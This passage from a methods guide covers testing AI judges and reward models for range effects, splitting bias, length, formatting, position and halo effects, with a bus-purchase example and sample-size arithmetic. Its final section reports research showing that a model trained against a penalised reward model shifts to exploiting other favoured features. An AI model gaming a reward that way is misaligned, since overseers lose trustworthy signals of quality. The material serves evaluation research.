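This gives 0.29 in both cases. As with the RSI, 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. A tester can also try several ranges, such as a quarter, half, double and four times the original, and plot the log-odds of the weight against ln T. The slope of the line is s. If the judge makes the same adjustment whether the range doubles or quadruples, it is responding to the fact that the range changed but not to the size of the change.

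Small changes of range give unreliable results. In the example, if the judge's answers vary by 0.02 either side of 0.45, the RSI varies from 0.23 to 0.49. Cutting the range to a fifth instead of a half would shrink that spread by almost half for a judge with the same RSI. But large changes make it riskier to assume that every euro or metre has equal value. Suppose the range of stopping distances narrows from 12–18 metres to 12–15, and the judge rates the improvement from 18 to 15 metres at 70 per cent of the value of the full improvement. The remaining range then covers 30 per cent of the original value, so T is 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the judge lowers the weight on braking from 0.5 to 0.45, its RSI is 0.26 instead of 0.36. The tester should therefore ask the judge how it values each half of the range before calculating T.

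Two more versions serve as controls. The first repeats the original ranges in different words, to show how much the weights vary even when the ranges stay the same. The second raises both ends of the price range by €50,000. This makes the buses more expensive but doesn't change the differences between their prices, so with linear values the weights should stay the same.

The question should be about the drop in price from €287,500 to €262,500. If it is only about how important price is, a judge that stays at 0.5 may be rating the importance of bus prices in general, so a low RSI isn't necessarily a mistake.

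### Keeping two options fixed

A third-option test measures the judge's choices instead of its stated weights. Bus A costs €280,000 and stops in 13 metres. Bus B costs €260,000 and stops in 16 metres. A third bus is never better than either of them, but its price or its stopping distance can widen a range:

| Version | Third bus | Price range | Range of stopping distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | €280,000, 16 m | €20,000 | 3 m |
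| Wide price range | €340,000, 16 m | €80,000 | 3 m |
| Wide braking range | €280,000, 25 m | €20,000 | 12 m |

The tester records how often the judge prefers Bus A to Bus B in each version. If the judge's preferences are stable, this rate should not change. Relative thinking predicts that a wide price range will make the €20,000 difference count for less, which helps Bus A, and that a wide braking range will make the 3-metre difference count for less, which helps Bus B. Focusing predicts the reverse in both cases.

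A formula puts all three on one scale by making the influence of a fixed difference proportional to Δ^g, where Δ is the range. A consistent judge has g = 0. If g is −0.3, quadrupling the price range gives the €20,000 difference the influence that €13,200 had before. If g is 0.3, it gives the difference the influence that €30,300 had before. In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) assume that influence falls as the range widens, but less than proportionally, which puts g between −1 and 0. If g were −1, a difference's influence would depend only on the percentage of the range it covers.

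The table includes a third bus even in the baseline because the number of options can affect choices by itself. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added one category to the list given to a commercial text classifier and measured the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival. Every kind of added category changed those odds. On a set of banking questions, the model's top choice changed for 5 to 6 per cent of questions when the added category was unrelated or similar to an existing one, and for 15 per cent when it was a near-copy.

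*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model and added many options. Each time the number of options doubled, the odds in favour of the correct category were multiplied by 1.3 to 1.7 for the base model and by 2.2 to 7.9 for a fine-tuned version. Neither experiment involved a range, since categories have no best and worst levels. But a tester who compared a set of two buses with a set of three could mistake this kind of effect for relative thinking or focusing.

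An extra option can also help or hurt the option it resembles, even if no range changes. In the banking test, an added category similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the opposite effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates with two qualifications. Adding a candidate who was clearly inferior to one of the originals made the models more likely to choose that original.

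Relative thinking can explain the effect of a decoy that widens a range, but not the effect of one that leaves every range unchanged. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes both effects to difficulty, arguing that decoys distort a choice only when the original options are hard to compare. As a control, a tester can add a decoy that widens no range, such as a bus at €270,000 that stops in 16 metres, which is worse than Bus B but not worse than Bus A. If it shifts the judge's choices as much as the €340,000 bus does, the wider range probably isn't the cause.

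The third bus also changes the average price. Bondi and colleagues kept the average constant by adding two contracts, one better than both fixed contracts and one worse, at equal distances from them. The average wage was 2.45 whether wages ran from 0.10 to 4.80 or only from 2.20 to 2.70. They had also run a pilot to find two fixed contracts that were about equally popular, so that a small change in weight could affect many choices.

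The same approach works for buses. One version widens the price range by adding two buses, one at €220,000 that stops in 13 metres and one at €320,000 that stops in 16. A second version widens the braking range instead. Bondi and colleagues gave each version to different participants, partly because people might remember the earlier ranges. A judge is easier to test in this respect, because the tester can show it every version in a fresh conversation and check whether its preference reverses.

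The test should use both short and long lists of objectives, because the effect of ranges in Bondi and colleagues' study depended on the number of attributes. The gap between the wide-task and wide-wage versions was only 0.9 points with two attributes, but with four it was 12.9 points in the direction of focusing. A judge might seem unaffected by ranges when comparing two objectives but be affected by them when using a longer rubric.

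The format of the options could matter too. In the human experiments in *Differences Attract*, focusing weakened when people saw numbers instead of graphs. A judge that shows no focusing with a text table might still show it with a chart.

### Rescaled travel costs

The closest published evidence on ranges comes from Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*. They had GPT-4o rank 13 driving routes that differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. They kept the times fixed and multiplied all the costs by one third, two thirds, one, four thirds or five thirds. They then fitted a choice model to the rankings and divided its time coefficient by its cost coefficient to get the dollar value of an hour saved.

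From their regression results, we can calculate this value for a woman in her twenties with a degree, who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business:

| Costs multiplied by | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | $10.90 |
| 2/3 | $20.10 |
| 1 | $27.50 |
| 4/3 | $34.10 |
| 5/3 | $43.00 |

The value of an hour rose 3.9-fold. It would have been the same in every row if an hour were worth a fixed amount to this traveller, and it would have risen exactly fivefold if GPT-4o had ranked the routes identically each time, regardless of the size of the costs.

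These figures also give a rough RSI. With a fixed value of time, the weight of cost relative to time should have grown fivefold along with the range of costs. It grew by a factor of only about 1.27 (5 / 3.9), which gives an RSI of 0.07 if we leave out the trucks. For weights inferred from choices, the logarithmic index s and the exponent of relative thinking g measure the same thing, because s = 1 + g. Here s is 0.15 and g is −0.85, so GPT-4o acted almost as if only a route's position within the range mattered.

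However, only the free route stayed the same across the sets, so this was not a third-option test. The average cost also rose with the range, and GPT-4o could reasonably have taken high tolls as a sign of an expensive region. The rankings may also give only a lower bound on the value of an hour. In the cheapest set, an hour saved cost $9.70 on average, and if the traveller would pay more than every saving on offer costs, the rankings can't show how much more. People's measured value of time also rises when the trade-offs on offer become more expensive. A tester could improve on this design by including the same two routes in every set and comparing how GPT-4o ranks them.

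### Ranges and reward models

A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and one answer, so the model will always pass a third-option test if the third option is a separate response. *Judged in Company* calls a grader separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items or on the item's position among them. A reward model used this way is separable by construction, so finding no change in its scores is not evidence about its preferences.

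To make the test meaningful, the prompt can either describe all three buses or state a range in words and leave out the third bus.

Bushong and colleagues stated ranges in words. They asked one group of people to imagine going to a store to buy a phone, expecting to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes there. Another group expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes. The researchers then told both groups to imagine that the phone cost $500 and that they had already spent 30 minutes in the store, and asked whether they would fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5. The group with the narrow price range was more willing to, as relative thinking predicts. A tester could put each story in a reward model's prompt and have the model score a reply that accepts the survey and one that declines it. But the two stories differ in both ranges, so the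 tester would need two more versions to find out whether price or time caused any difference.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also supply a range. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, had four models from that period choose between imaginary slot machines. The machines came in fixed pairs, and the models saw what both machines paid in each round. Later, the models had to choose between machines from different pairs. The researchers described the value of a payoff x as

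v(x) = (1 − ω) × x scaled to all payoffs so far + ω × x scaled to the current round

Suppose payoffs so far have run from $12 to $39, and one round pays $20 on one machine and $18 on the other. On a 0-to-1 scale covering all payoffs so far, these are worth 0.30 and 0.22. On a scale covering only the current round, they are worth 1 and 0. If ω is 0.5, the values are the averages of the two scales, 0.65 and 0.11, so the $2 difference looks much larger than it does on the full scale.

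In one of the five tasks, a player who always maximised payoffs would have chosen the machine that did better within its original pair 62.5 per cent of the time. The models chose it 72.1 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt, and 92.6 per cent when the prompt stated the difference between the payoffs in each round. This bias was significant in two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with the stated differences. These models are old, so the numbers may not apply to current judges, but the experiment shows why a tester should not reuse a conversation that contains other prices.

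A reward model could also learn a range effect from its training ratings. If the people who rated answers saw lengths from 50 to 2,000 words, they might have treated a difference of 100 words as trivial, and the reward model could learn to do the same. Later prompts might not reveal this effect. To measure it, a tester would need to train two reward models on ratings of the same pairs, with each model's ratings coming from people who had seen a different range.

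### When the range is informative

A judge can respond to a range without being biased, because a range can give meaning to an unfamiliar scale, as it did for Beattie and Baron's leadership scores. In *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, Yeung and Soman (2005) tested whether ranges matter mainly for attributes with unfamiliar scales. In their study, 120 students compared two handheld computers. These two stayed the same, while four others had either a narrow or a wide range of price and quality. Some students saw only raw details, such as memory, screen size and monthly payments. Others also saw a single figure for price, quality or both.

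When price was easy to judge and quality was hard, widening the ranges moved the average preference from 6.27 to 4.53 on a nine-point scale, towards the cheaper computer. When quality was easy to judge and price was hard, the average moved from 4.73 to 6.27, towards the more expensive one. In both cases, the students gave less weight to the attribute they found harder to judge. When both attributes were easy or both were hard, the average barely moved.

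To separate learning from bias, the tester can therefore run the third-option test twice, once with familiar units and once with an unexplained score, such as 40 points on a comfort index. A shift that appears only with the comfort index may be a sensible use of context. A shift that also appears with euros and metres is harder to defend, because the judge doesn't need context to interpret these units.

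The tester can make the range uninformative in several ways. One is to explain in every version what each level means, for example how many injuries a year the town can expect with each stopping distance. Another is to include the same market prices in every prompt, so that the judge learns nothing new about the market from a €340,000 bus. The tester can also state that a computer picked the third bus at random and that the town cannot buy it. A fixed budget also helps, since the judge might otherwise take an expensive bus as a sign that the town is rich.

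The tester also has to prevent the model from inferring the level of one objective from another. In a follow-up study, Yeung and Soman gave people only the prices of hotel rooms, so they had to guess the quality from the price. Widening the price range did not change how large the price difference between two rooms seemed, but it made the difference in quality seem smaller. The average preference for the more expensive room fell from 4.76 to 3.06. A price range can evidently affect an objective missing from the prompt, so each version of the prompt should include the level of every objective that matters.

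### Other answers in the same prompt

People often have a judge grade many answers in one prompt to save money, which gives the judge a range to compare each answer against. In *Judged in Company*, five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each graded the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25. On two tasks, identifying harmful comments and grading short answers, regrouping the items into new random batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items or rewording the instruction did. One model marked a student's answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, but as only partly correct in two of three batches. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions.

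Range effects may account for little of this variation. Most of it came from the order of the other items and the item's own position. The choice of items in the batch explained only 11 to 22 per cent, and because the items were chosen at random, the experiment did not systematically vary the range of quality. To test for range effects, a tester could keep an essay in the same position and surround it with either 24 middling essays or 12 terrible and 12 excellent ones.

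Shuffling the items and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem, although it is the usual remedy, as *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) explains. In *Judged in Company*, 52 to 60 per cent of the changes in decisions remained after a majority vote over nine orders of each batch.

The judge's earlier verdicts also affect its later decisions. Replacing those verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, while replacing the texts of the other items changed 9 to 26 per cent. In a third-option test, the judge should therefore choose between Bus A and Bus B without first rating the third bus.

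Context can also affect different judges in opposite ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing what six other people had said about the question. Seeing these opinions made the measured effect of peer pressure on the answers larger for some judges and smaller for others. The opinions were claims about what was true, not levels of an objective, so this isn't a range effect. But if judges differ as much in their response to ranges, averaging their results could cancel out one judge's relative thinking with another's focusing.

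### Response scales and effective weights

A response scale is the set of numbers a judge may answer with, and a range is how widely the options differ. They are easy to confuse because an extreme option widens the range and can also change how the judge uses its response scale. Suppose a judge rates Bus A 8 and Bus B 3 out of 10. After a terrible third bus is added, the judge rates the new bus 1 and raises A to 9 and B to 7. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 5 points to 2, but the judge may still value money and braking exactly as before.

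To tell whether the price range has changed the influence of price or only squeezed the judge's ratings together, the tester should estimate the effects of price and braking separately. If the ratings have only been squeezed, both effects shrink by the same proportion, and the price increase that offsets a shorter stopping distance stays the same. If the influence of price has changed, that trade-off changes too. The tester can also have the judge choose between the buses, which is how Yeung and Soman confirmed their results.

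Seeing other outcomes can greatly change how models use a response scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how gains and losses would feel on a scale from −50 to 50. When two models rated each amount alone, their ratings grew roughly with the amount raised to the power of 0.16 to 0.20, so a gain ten times as large got a rating at most about 1.6 times as high. When they rated all the same amounts together on the same scale, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and a tenfold gain got a rating about 7 to 10 times as high.

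Ratings given one at a time also tend to bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of papers mostly fell at 6 and 7. In its own experiment, rating papers separately put them in order about as well as comparing them in pairs. The separate ratings were poorly spread out, and pairwise comparison looked better until the researchers adjusted for where each method placed its scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Bunched and noisy ratings could easily hide a small range effect, so a tester should use a finer response scale or average several ratings.

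Bunching also affects how much a criterion counts. A criterion's points in the rubric are its nominal weight, which is how much it could change the total. Its effective weight depends on how much the scores actually differ. If every answer gets 19 or 20 on a 20-point criterion, that criterion can separate two answers by at most 1 point, while a 5-point criterion can separate them by 5 if its scores use the whole scale.

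In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored 24 Korean essays by language models and six by students, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays received the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings, and the maximum for register (a level of formality that fits the genre) in 70. So the spelling criterion could not affect the ranking of the models' essays, and the register criterion could hardly affect it, however many points the rubric gave either criterion.

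Yet these two criteria contributed 8.19 points, or 44.7 per cent, of the models' 18.35-point lead when Park and Han compared the models with the students. The nominal weights were the same in both comparisons, but the students' essays widened the range of scores. Testers should therefore expect a criterion's effective weight to change when they change the set of answers. This isn't a bias in the readers or the rubric, since a criterion should not decide between essays that are equally good on it.

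Stretching each criterion's scores to the same spread would create a new problem. If the two lower ratings for register were equal, standardising the 72 ratings would put those two nearly six standard deviations below the average. A minor lapse in register could then outweigh large differences in the quality of the argument. Monat's car buyer had the same problem.

### Explicit ranges and fixed reference levels

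The simplest remedy is to state the range. Swing questions do this in a reweighting test. In a third-option test, the tester can add a sentence to every version of the prompt that gives the same market range, such as €200,000 to €400,000 for suitable buses, and instructs the judge to evaluate prices against it. The tester then runs each version with and without this sentence and compares the shifts. Stating a range only for price could draw attention to price and increase its weight, so the sentence should give a range for every objective.

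The tester can make the range explicit by describing two reference buses in every version, one costing €200,000 and stopping in 10 metres, the other costing €400,000 and stopping in 30. The third bus then falls inside both ranges in every version. If its effect disappears, the range was probably the cause. If the effect remains, the judge may be reacting to resemblance between the options, or to how they are spread within the range, as people did in Daviet and Webb's experiment.

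There is some evidence that references improve judges' accuracy. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four responses to each of 1,753 requests, one response at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. A judgment counted as correct only if the best response got the highest score without a tie. Showing the judge a scored example raised accuracy from 71.7 per cent to 72.4 per cent with a good example and 73.8 per cent with a bad one. An example from a different category of task did as well as a good one from the same category, which suggests that the examples helped judges use the scale but didn't teach them much about the task.

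Averaging eight scores for each response helped far more, raising accuracy to 81.5 per cent and cutting ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. Adding a bad example as well raised accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Averaging is therefore the better remedy for noisy scores. But it can't correct a range effect that pushes every score in the same direction, and Lail and Markham didn't test whether references can.

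The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied evaluations in which a judge compares every model's answers with those of one reference model. Depending on the judge, the correlation with human judgments was 0.181 to 0.305 higher with the best reference than with the worst. A tester should try at least two sets of reference buses. If the judge's trade-off between price and braking depends on the set, the references have only replaced one source of range effects with another.

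Judging each option in a separate prompt prevents a third option from having any effect, and *Judged in Company* recommends it for ambiguous items. But isolated ratings can be heavily compressed, as the experiment on gains and losses showed. Including the same references in every prompt might avoid both problems, since the judge would always have the same basis for comparison. To check that this hasn't made the judge insensitive to price, the tester can keep raising the price of Bus A. If the judge still rates Bus A above Bus B when Bus A costs €400,000, it may be ignoring price altogether.

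## Ruling out other explanations and analysing the results

Splitting safety into crash protection, braking and fire resistance also makes the description longer, adds two headings and pushes cost and comfort down the list. A judge that favours long text, lists or early items could appear to have a splitting bias. This is less of a problem in range tests, because every version can describe the same number of buses in the same format.

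### Length

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how seven language-model judges respond to length. They took 500 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, padded one answer with redundant phrases and measured the share of verdicts that changed. Judges sometimes change a verdict even when given the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the prompt unchanged, and called the remainder the excess.

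The five judges from 2026 were biased against padding. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while padding the worse answer changed at most 3. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased towards padded answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama models preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually chose the longer one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found length effects about a tenth the size of those in studies from 2023, but used only one rubric.

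Added length could therefore produce what looks like a splitting bias in a judge that scores longer text higher, or hide a real one in a judge that scores padding lower. These experiments lengthened answers, but a splitting test lengthens the description of an objective, so the tester has to measure the effect of length again for descriptions.

The control is a text as long as the split version that keeps safety as a single objective, such as "safety, meaning how well the bus protects the people in and around it from harm". If this raises safety's weight as much as splitting does, the extra words can explain the effect. The tester should also lengthen the descriptions of cost and comfort, one at a time, to find out whether extra words raise the weight of any objective or only that of safety.

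Rewriting a text to change its length can also change other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by rewriting every answer twice. A model added a feature, such as length, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so most side effects of rewriting were present in both. Having people check the texts also helps. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for rewrites that changed length or tone.

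### Lists and headings

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three judges on such pairs. The models chose the version with list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for the longer version. People often liked the lists too, and reward models disagreed with people about structure in only about 15 per cent of cases.

Reward models and people disagreed in more than half of the cases about vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A preference for vague answers resembles a splitting bias because vague answers mention more points. They also say less about each point, so this result can't show that the number of points caused the preference.

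In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the worse of two answers attractive formatting and removed such formatting from the better one. This reversed 12 to 62 per cent of previously correct verdicts across 11 judges, and 20 to 50 per cent across seven reward models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results are a good reason to check layout separately.

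To check whether bullet points cause the effect, the tester writes the whole and the divided descriptions in two layouts, as a bulleted list and as a plain sentence: "The buses differ in crash protection, braking, fire resistance, cost and comfort." If dividing safety raises its weight only in the lists, the layout matters. If the weight rises equally in both layouts, bullet points can't explain the rise.

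### Position

The order of two answers affects current judges much less than older ones. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers, the 2026 judges changed their verdicts in 1 to 6 cases per 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The excess for these models was 8 to 24 per 100 even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so such an instruction can't replace swapping the answers.

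Order within a list of criteria is a bigger concern. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The study tested scores rather than weights, but dividing safety also changes positions. If safety comes first, dividing it into three moves cost from second place to fourth.

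A tester can rotate the headings in the same way. If there are five headings, the five rotations and their reverses put every heading in every position twice. Rotation mostly keeps the parts of safety together, so the tester should also try random orders. In Guhling and Römeis's gambling experiment, moving some of the parts away from the others weakened the splitting effect.

Averaging over a few orders of the score options gives most of the benefit of using many. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the order of the options, from 1 to 5, and measured how much averaging over several orders improved agreement with human ratings. Three orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87 per cent. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8 per cent. Describing the options in prose instead of a list made the position preferences about 20 per cent stronger, so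 the plain-sentence versions need their options rotated too.

### Similar scores across criteria

Raters often let their general impression of a work affect its score on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, criterion difficulty and each judge's strictness, then measured how strongly the remaining scores correlated. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

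Halo is not clearly worse in AI judges than in people. When judges and two trained human raters scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more affected human. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that the judges were worse, but it used different essays for judges and people.

Splitting can change a score through a halo effect even when a formula fixes safety's total weight at 0.40. Suppose a bus deserves 1 on safety and 0 on cost and comfort, but 30 per cent of each criterion's score comes from a general impression, equal to the share of headings on which the bus does well. With three headings, the bus scores 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.38. Dividing safety into three parts raises the impression from 0.33 to 0.60 and the score to 0.46.

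Scoring one criterion per call prevents this, because the judge never sees the full list. When Sunkavalli tried it with six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default for the same reason and runs the whole rubric at once as a comparison. A splitting test needs both modes. If splitting safety into several items changes the scores only when the judge sees the whole list, the list is affecting its verdicts on individual items. Separate calls can't test how the judge weighs objectives, because the judge never compares them.

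Separate calls may also introduce a different error. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on finding problems in role-play dialogues. Judges that checked all the dimensions at once never reported more than about 15 problems, even when there were 20. Checking one dimension at a time removed this ceiling, but the judges then reported one or two problems in flawless dialogues. If that happened in every call, dividing safety into three would triple the number of false problems and lower the safety score. Including a flawless option would reveal this error.

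### A judge that gives everything equal weight

The most misleading judge gives every item on the list the same weight, whatever the objectives are. Safety gets 0.33 when it is one of three headings and a total of 0.60 when it is split into three of five. If the price range doubles, the weight on price stays at 0.33, so the RSI is 0. This looks like an extreme case of both human biases, but the judge hasn't weighed the objectives against each other.

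The equal-weight anchor is a milder version of this habit, and it also produces both biases. The judge from the splitting example, which stops halfway between equal weights and its true weights, would also adjust its weights too little when a range changes. If there are two objectives and the weight on price should fall from 0.5 to 0.333, this judge would lower it only to 0.417, for an RSI of 0.57. Both biases in one judge may therefore have the same cause.

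Three checks help to tell such judges apart:

- **A dominated option.** The tester offers two buses, one of which is better on everything. A judge that ignores the facts about the buses will often pick the worse one. A judge that reads the facts but counts headings will pass this check, so it isn't enough by itself.
- **A trivial objective.** The tester adds the colour of the driver's key ring to the list. If it gets as much weight as safety, the judge is not weighing importance. To test choices, the tester can compare a much safer bus with one that has a nicer key ring and a nicer font on its tickets. A judge that counts headings will choose the second bus, two to one.
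- **Repeated runs.** Random weights also average out to equal weights, much as human weights can average 1/n although few people weight everything equally. Only the individual answers show the difference.

The table shows what to expect from four kinds of judge when safety's true weight is 0.40:

| | Always equal weights | Random weights | Halfway to equal weights | Consistent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
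| Safety, one of three headings | 0.33 | 0.33 on average | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Safety, three of five headings | 0.60 | 0.60 on average | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| RSI | 0 | About 0 on average | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Key ring colour | Same as safety | Same as safety on average | Less than safety | Almost nothing |
| Repeated runs | Identical | Widely scattered | Close to one value | Close to one value |

Repeated runs can also show whether a judge sometimes falls back on equal weights or always moves part of the way towards them. If safety's true weight is 0.60 and its equal weight is 0.33, a judge that uses equal weights in 30 per cent of runs gives safety an average weight of 0.52, and so does a judge that moves 30 per cent of the way towards equal weights in every run. The first judge's answers cluster at 0.33 and 0.60, while the second's cluster at 0.52.

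A judge that fails these checks still belongs in the results, because its verdicts change when someone divides an objective, and that matters to anyone who uses it. But the tester should report that the judge counts items, not that it adjusts its weights too little.

### From individual runs to a result

A test needs many scenarios, such as choosing a bus, a boiler or a holiday. For each scenario, the tester averages the divided objective's total weight over all wordings, orders and runs, then subtracts the same average for the undivided control of equal length. This gives one paired shift per scenario. Pairing removes differences between scenarios in how much weight the objective deserves.

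The tester needs several wordings because one may not be typical. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the ranking of judges from strictest to most lenient changed little in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but much more in English (0.56). Updates to a model can matter even more. One update moved average scores by 133 points out of 1,000, so the tester should run both descriptions on the same version of a judge and alternate between them.

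The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the average shift by resampling the scenarios. They draw as many scenarios as the test contained, at random and with repeats allowed, average their shifts, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of those averages form a 95 per cent interval. The tester needs to keep all the runs of a scenario together, because treating ten nearly identical runs of each scenario as independent evidence would make the interval less than a third of its proper width.

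Tests based on verdicts need a correction for chance, so the tester uses the excess, which is the number of changes beyond those seen on a plain repeat. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts per 100 on a plain repeat, and dividing safety would by itself change 20. Chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so the tester sees 26 changes. Subtracting 10 leaves an excess of 16. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess can understate an effect in this way but doesn't overstate it.

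The excess does not show which way the verdicts moved, however, and this matters for a splitting bias. When Zhou and colleagues added misleading features, one of the reward models they tested changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong, or 11.4 per cent of its correct verdicts. But it also changed 243 from wrong to right, and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A splitting test should likewise compare the number of verdicts that move towards the safer bus with the number that move away from it.

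Any average across judges should come last, since Gemini's preference for longer answers and Claude's for shorter ones would partly cancel out.

### Choosing a sample size

With enough data, even a negligible shift becomes statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues found significant effects in 81 of 88 combinations of decision model and test. They had decided that an effect mattered only if it changed at least 5 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and the whole interval was above that level in only 43 combinations.

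A tester should therefore decide the smallest shift that matters before collecting data, preferably by working out its consequences. In the bus example from the section on splitting, adding 0.03 to safety's weight and taking it equally from the other two weights improves Bus A's position by 0.042 on the 0-to-1 scale. If decisions that close are common, 0.03 is a reasonable target.

The number of scenarios also depends on how much the paired shifts vary, which a small pilot can estimate. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the tester needs

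n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 / 0.03)² = 87.1

or 88 scenarios after rounding up. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.03. A t-test needs one or two more. Halving the target to 0.015 would quadruple the requirement to about 350.

Extra runs can replace some of the scenarios, but only if much of the variation comes from the judge's own inconsistency. Suppose the true shifts vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the noise in a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of 0.08. The total standard deviation is then √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Averaging four pairs of runs per scenario halves the noise and lowers the total to 0.072, so 46 scenarios are enough. At least 32 scenarios are needed however many runs are averaged.

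### Showing that there is no effect

A test that is too small can miss a real bias, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. To support a finding of no effect, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every shift large enough to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +0.03 or more and one against a shift of −0.03 or less. The judge passes both at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent interval for its average shift lies entirely between −0.03 and +0.03.

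With 88 scenarios and a standard deviation of 0.10, that interval extends about 0.0175 either side of the average:

| Average shift | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.008 to 0.028 | −0.011 to 0.031 | No shift large enough to matter |
| 0.020 | 0.002 to 0.038 | −0.001 to 0.041 | Inconclusive |
| 0.040 | 0.022 to 0.058 | 0.019 to 0.061 | A shift, though possibly smaller than 0.03 |

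With 88 scenarios, a judge with no bias would pass this equivalence test only 76 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes 96 scenarios, so a tester who hopes to clear a judge of bias should plan for the larger number.

Sunkavalli used this kind of test to check whether updates to a model changed its agreement with human scores by less than 0.02. None of the five updates passed. For four of them, the interval excluded zero, so agreement had changed. The fifth had an interval from −0.013 to 0.030, so agreement may not have changed at all, or may have changed by more than 0.02.

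Range tests work the same way with different targets. For stated weights, the interval for the RSI has to lie close to 1, say between 0.9 and 1.1. For choices, the target is no change in preference between the two fixed buses.

### Testing again after a correction

After correcting a splitting bias, a developer has to run all the tests again, including those the judge passed, because removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small language model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for long answers. The penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.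 Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have missed the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the features that a reward model favours. When a penalty reduces the reward for one feature, training pushes the model being trained towards the others. The number of headings, the length of an answer and its formatting are probably correlated in the same way. If a developer penalises extra headings, the model might put three safety points under one long heading and benefit from the reward model's preference for length instead.

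Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out that the bias has moved instead of disappearing. Lamparth and colleagues prove that successful correction, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical results on such a set, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers that the trained model later produces, and the same corrected reward model can lead to different outcomes with different starting models. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared and not moved.

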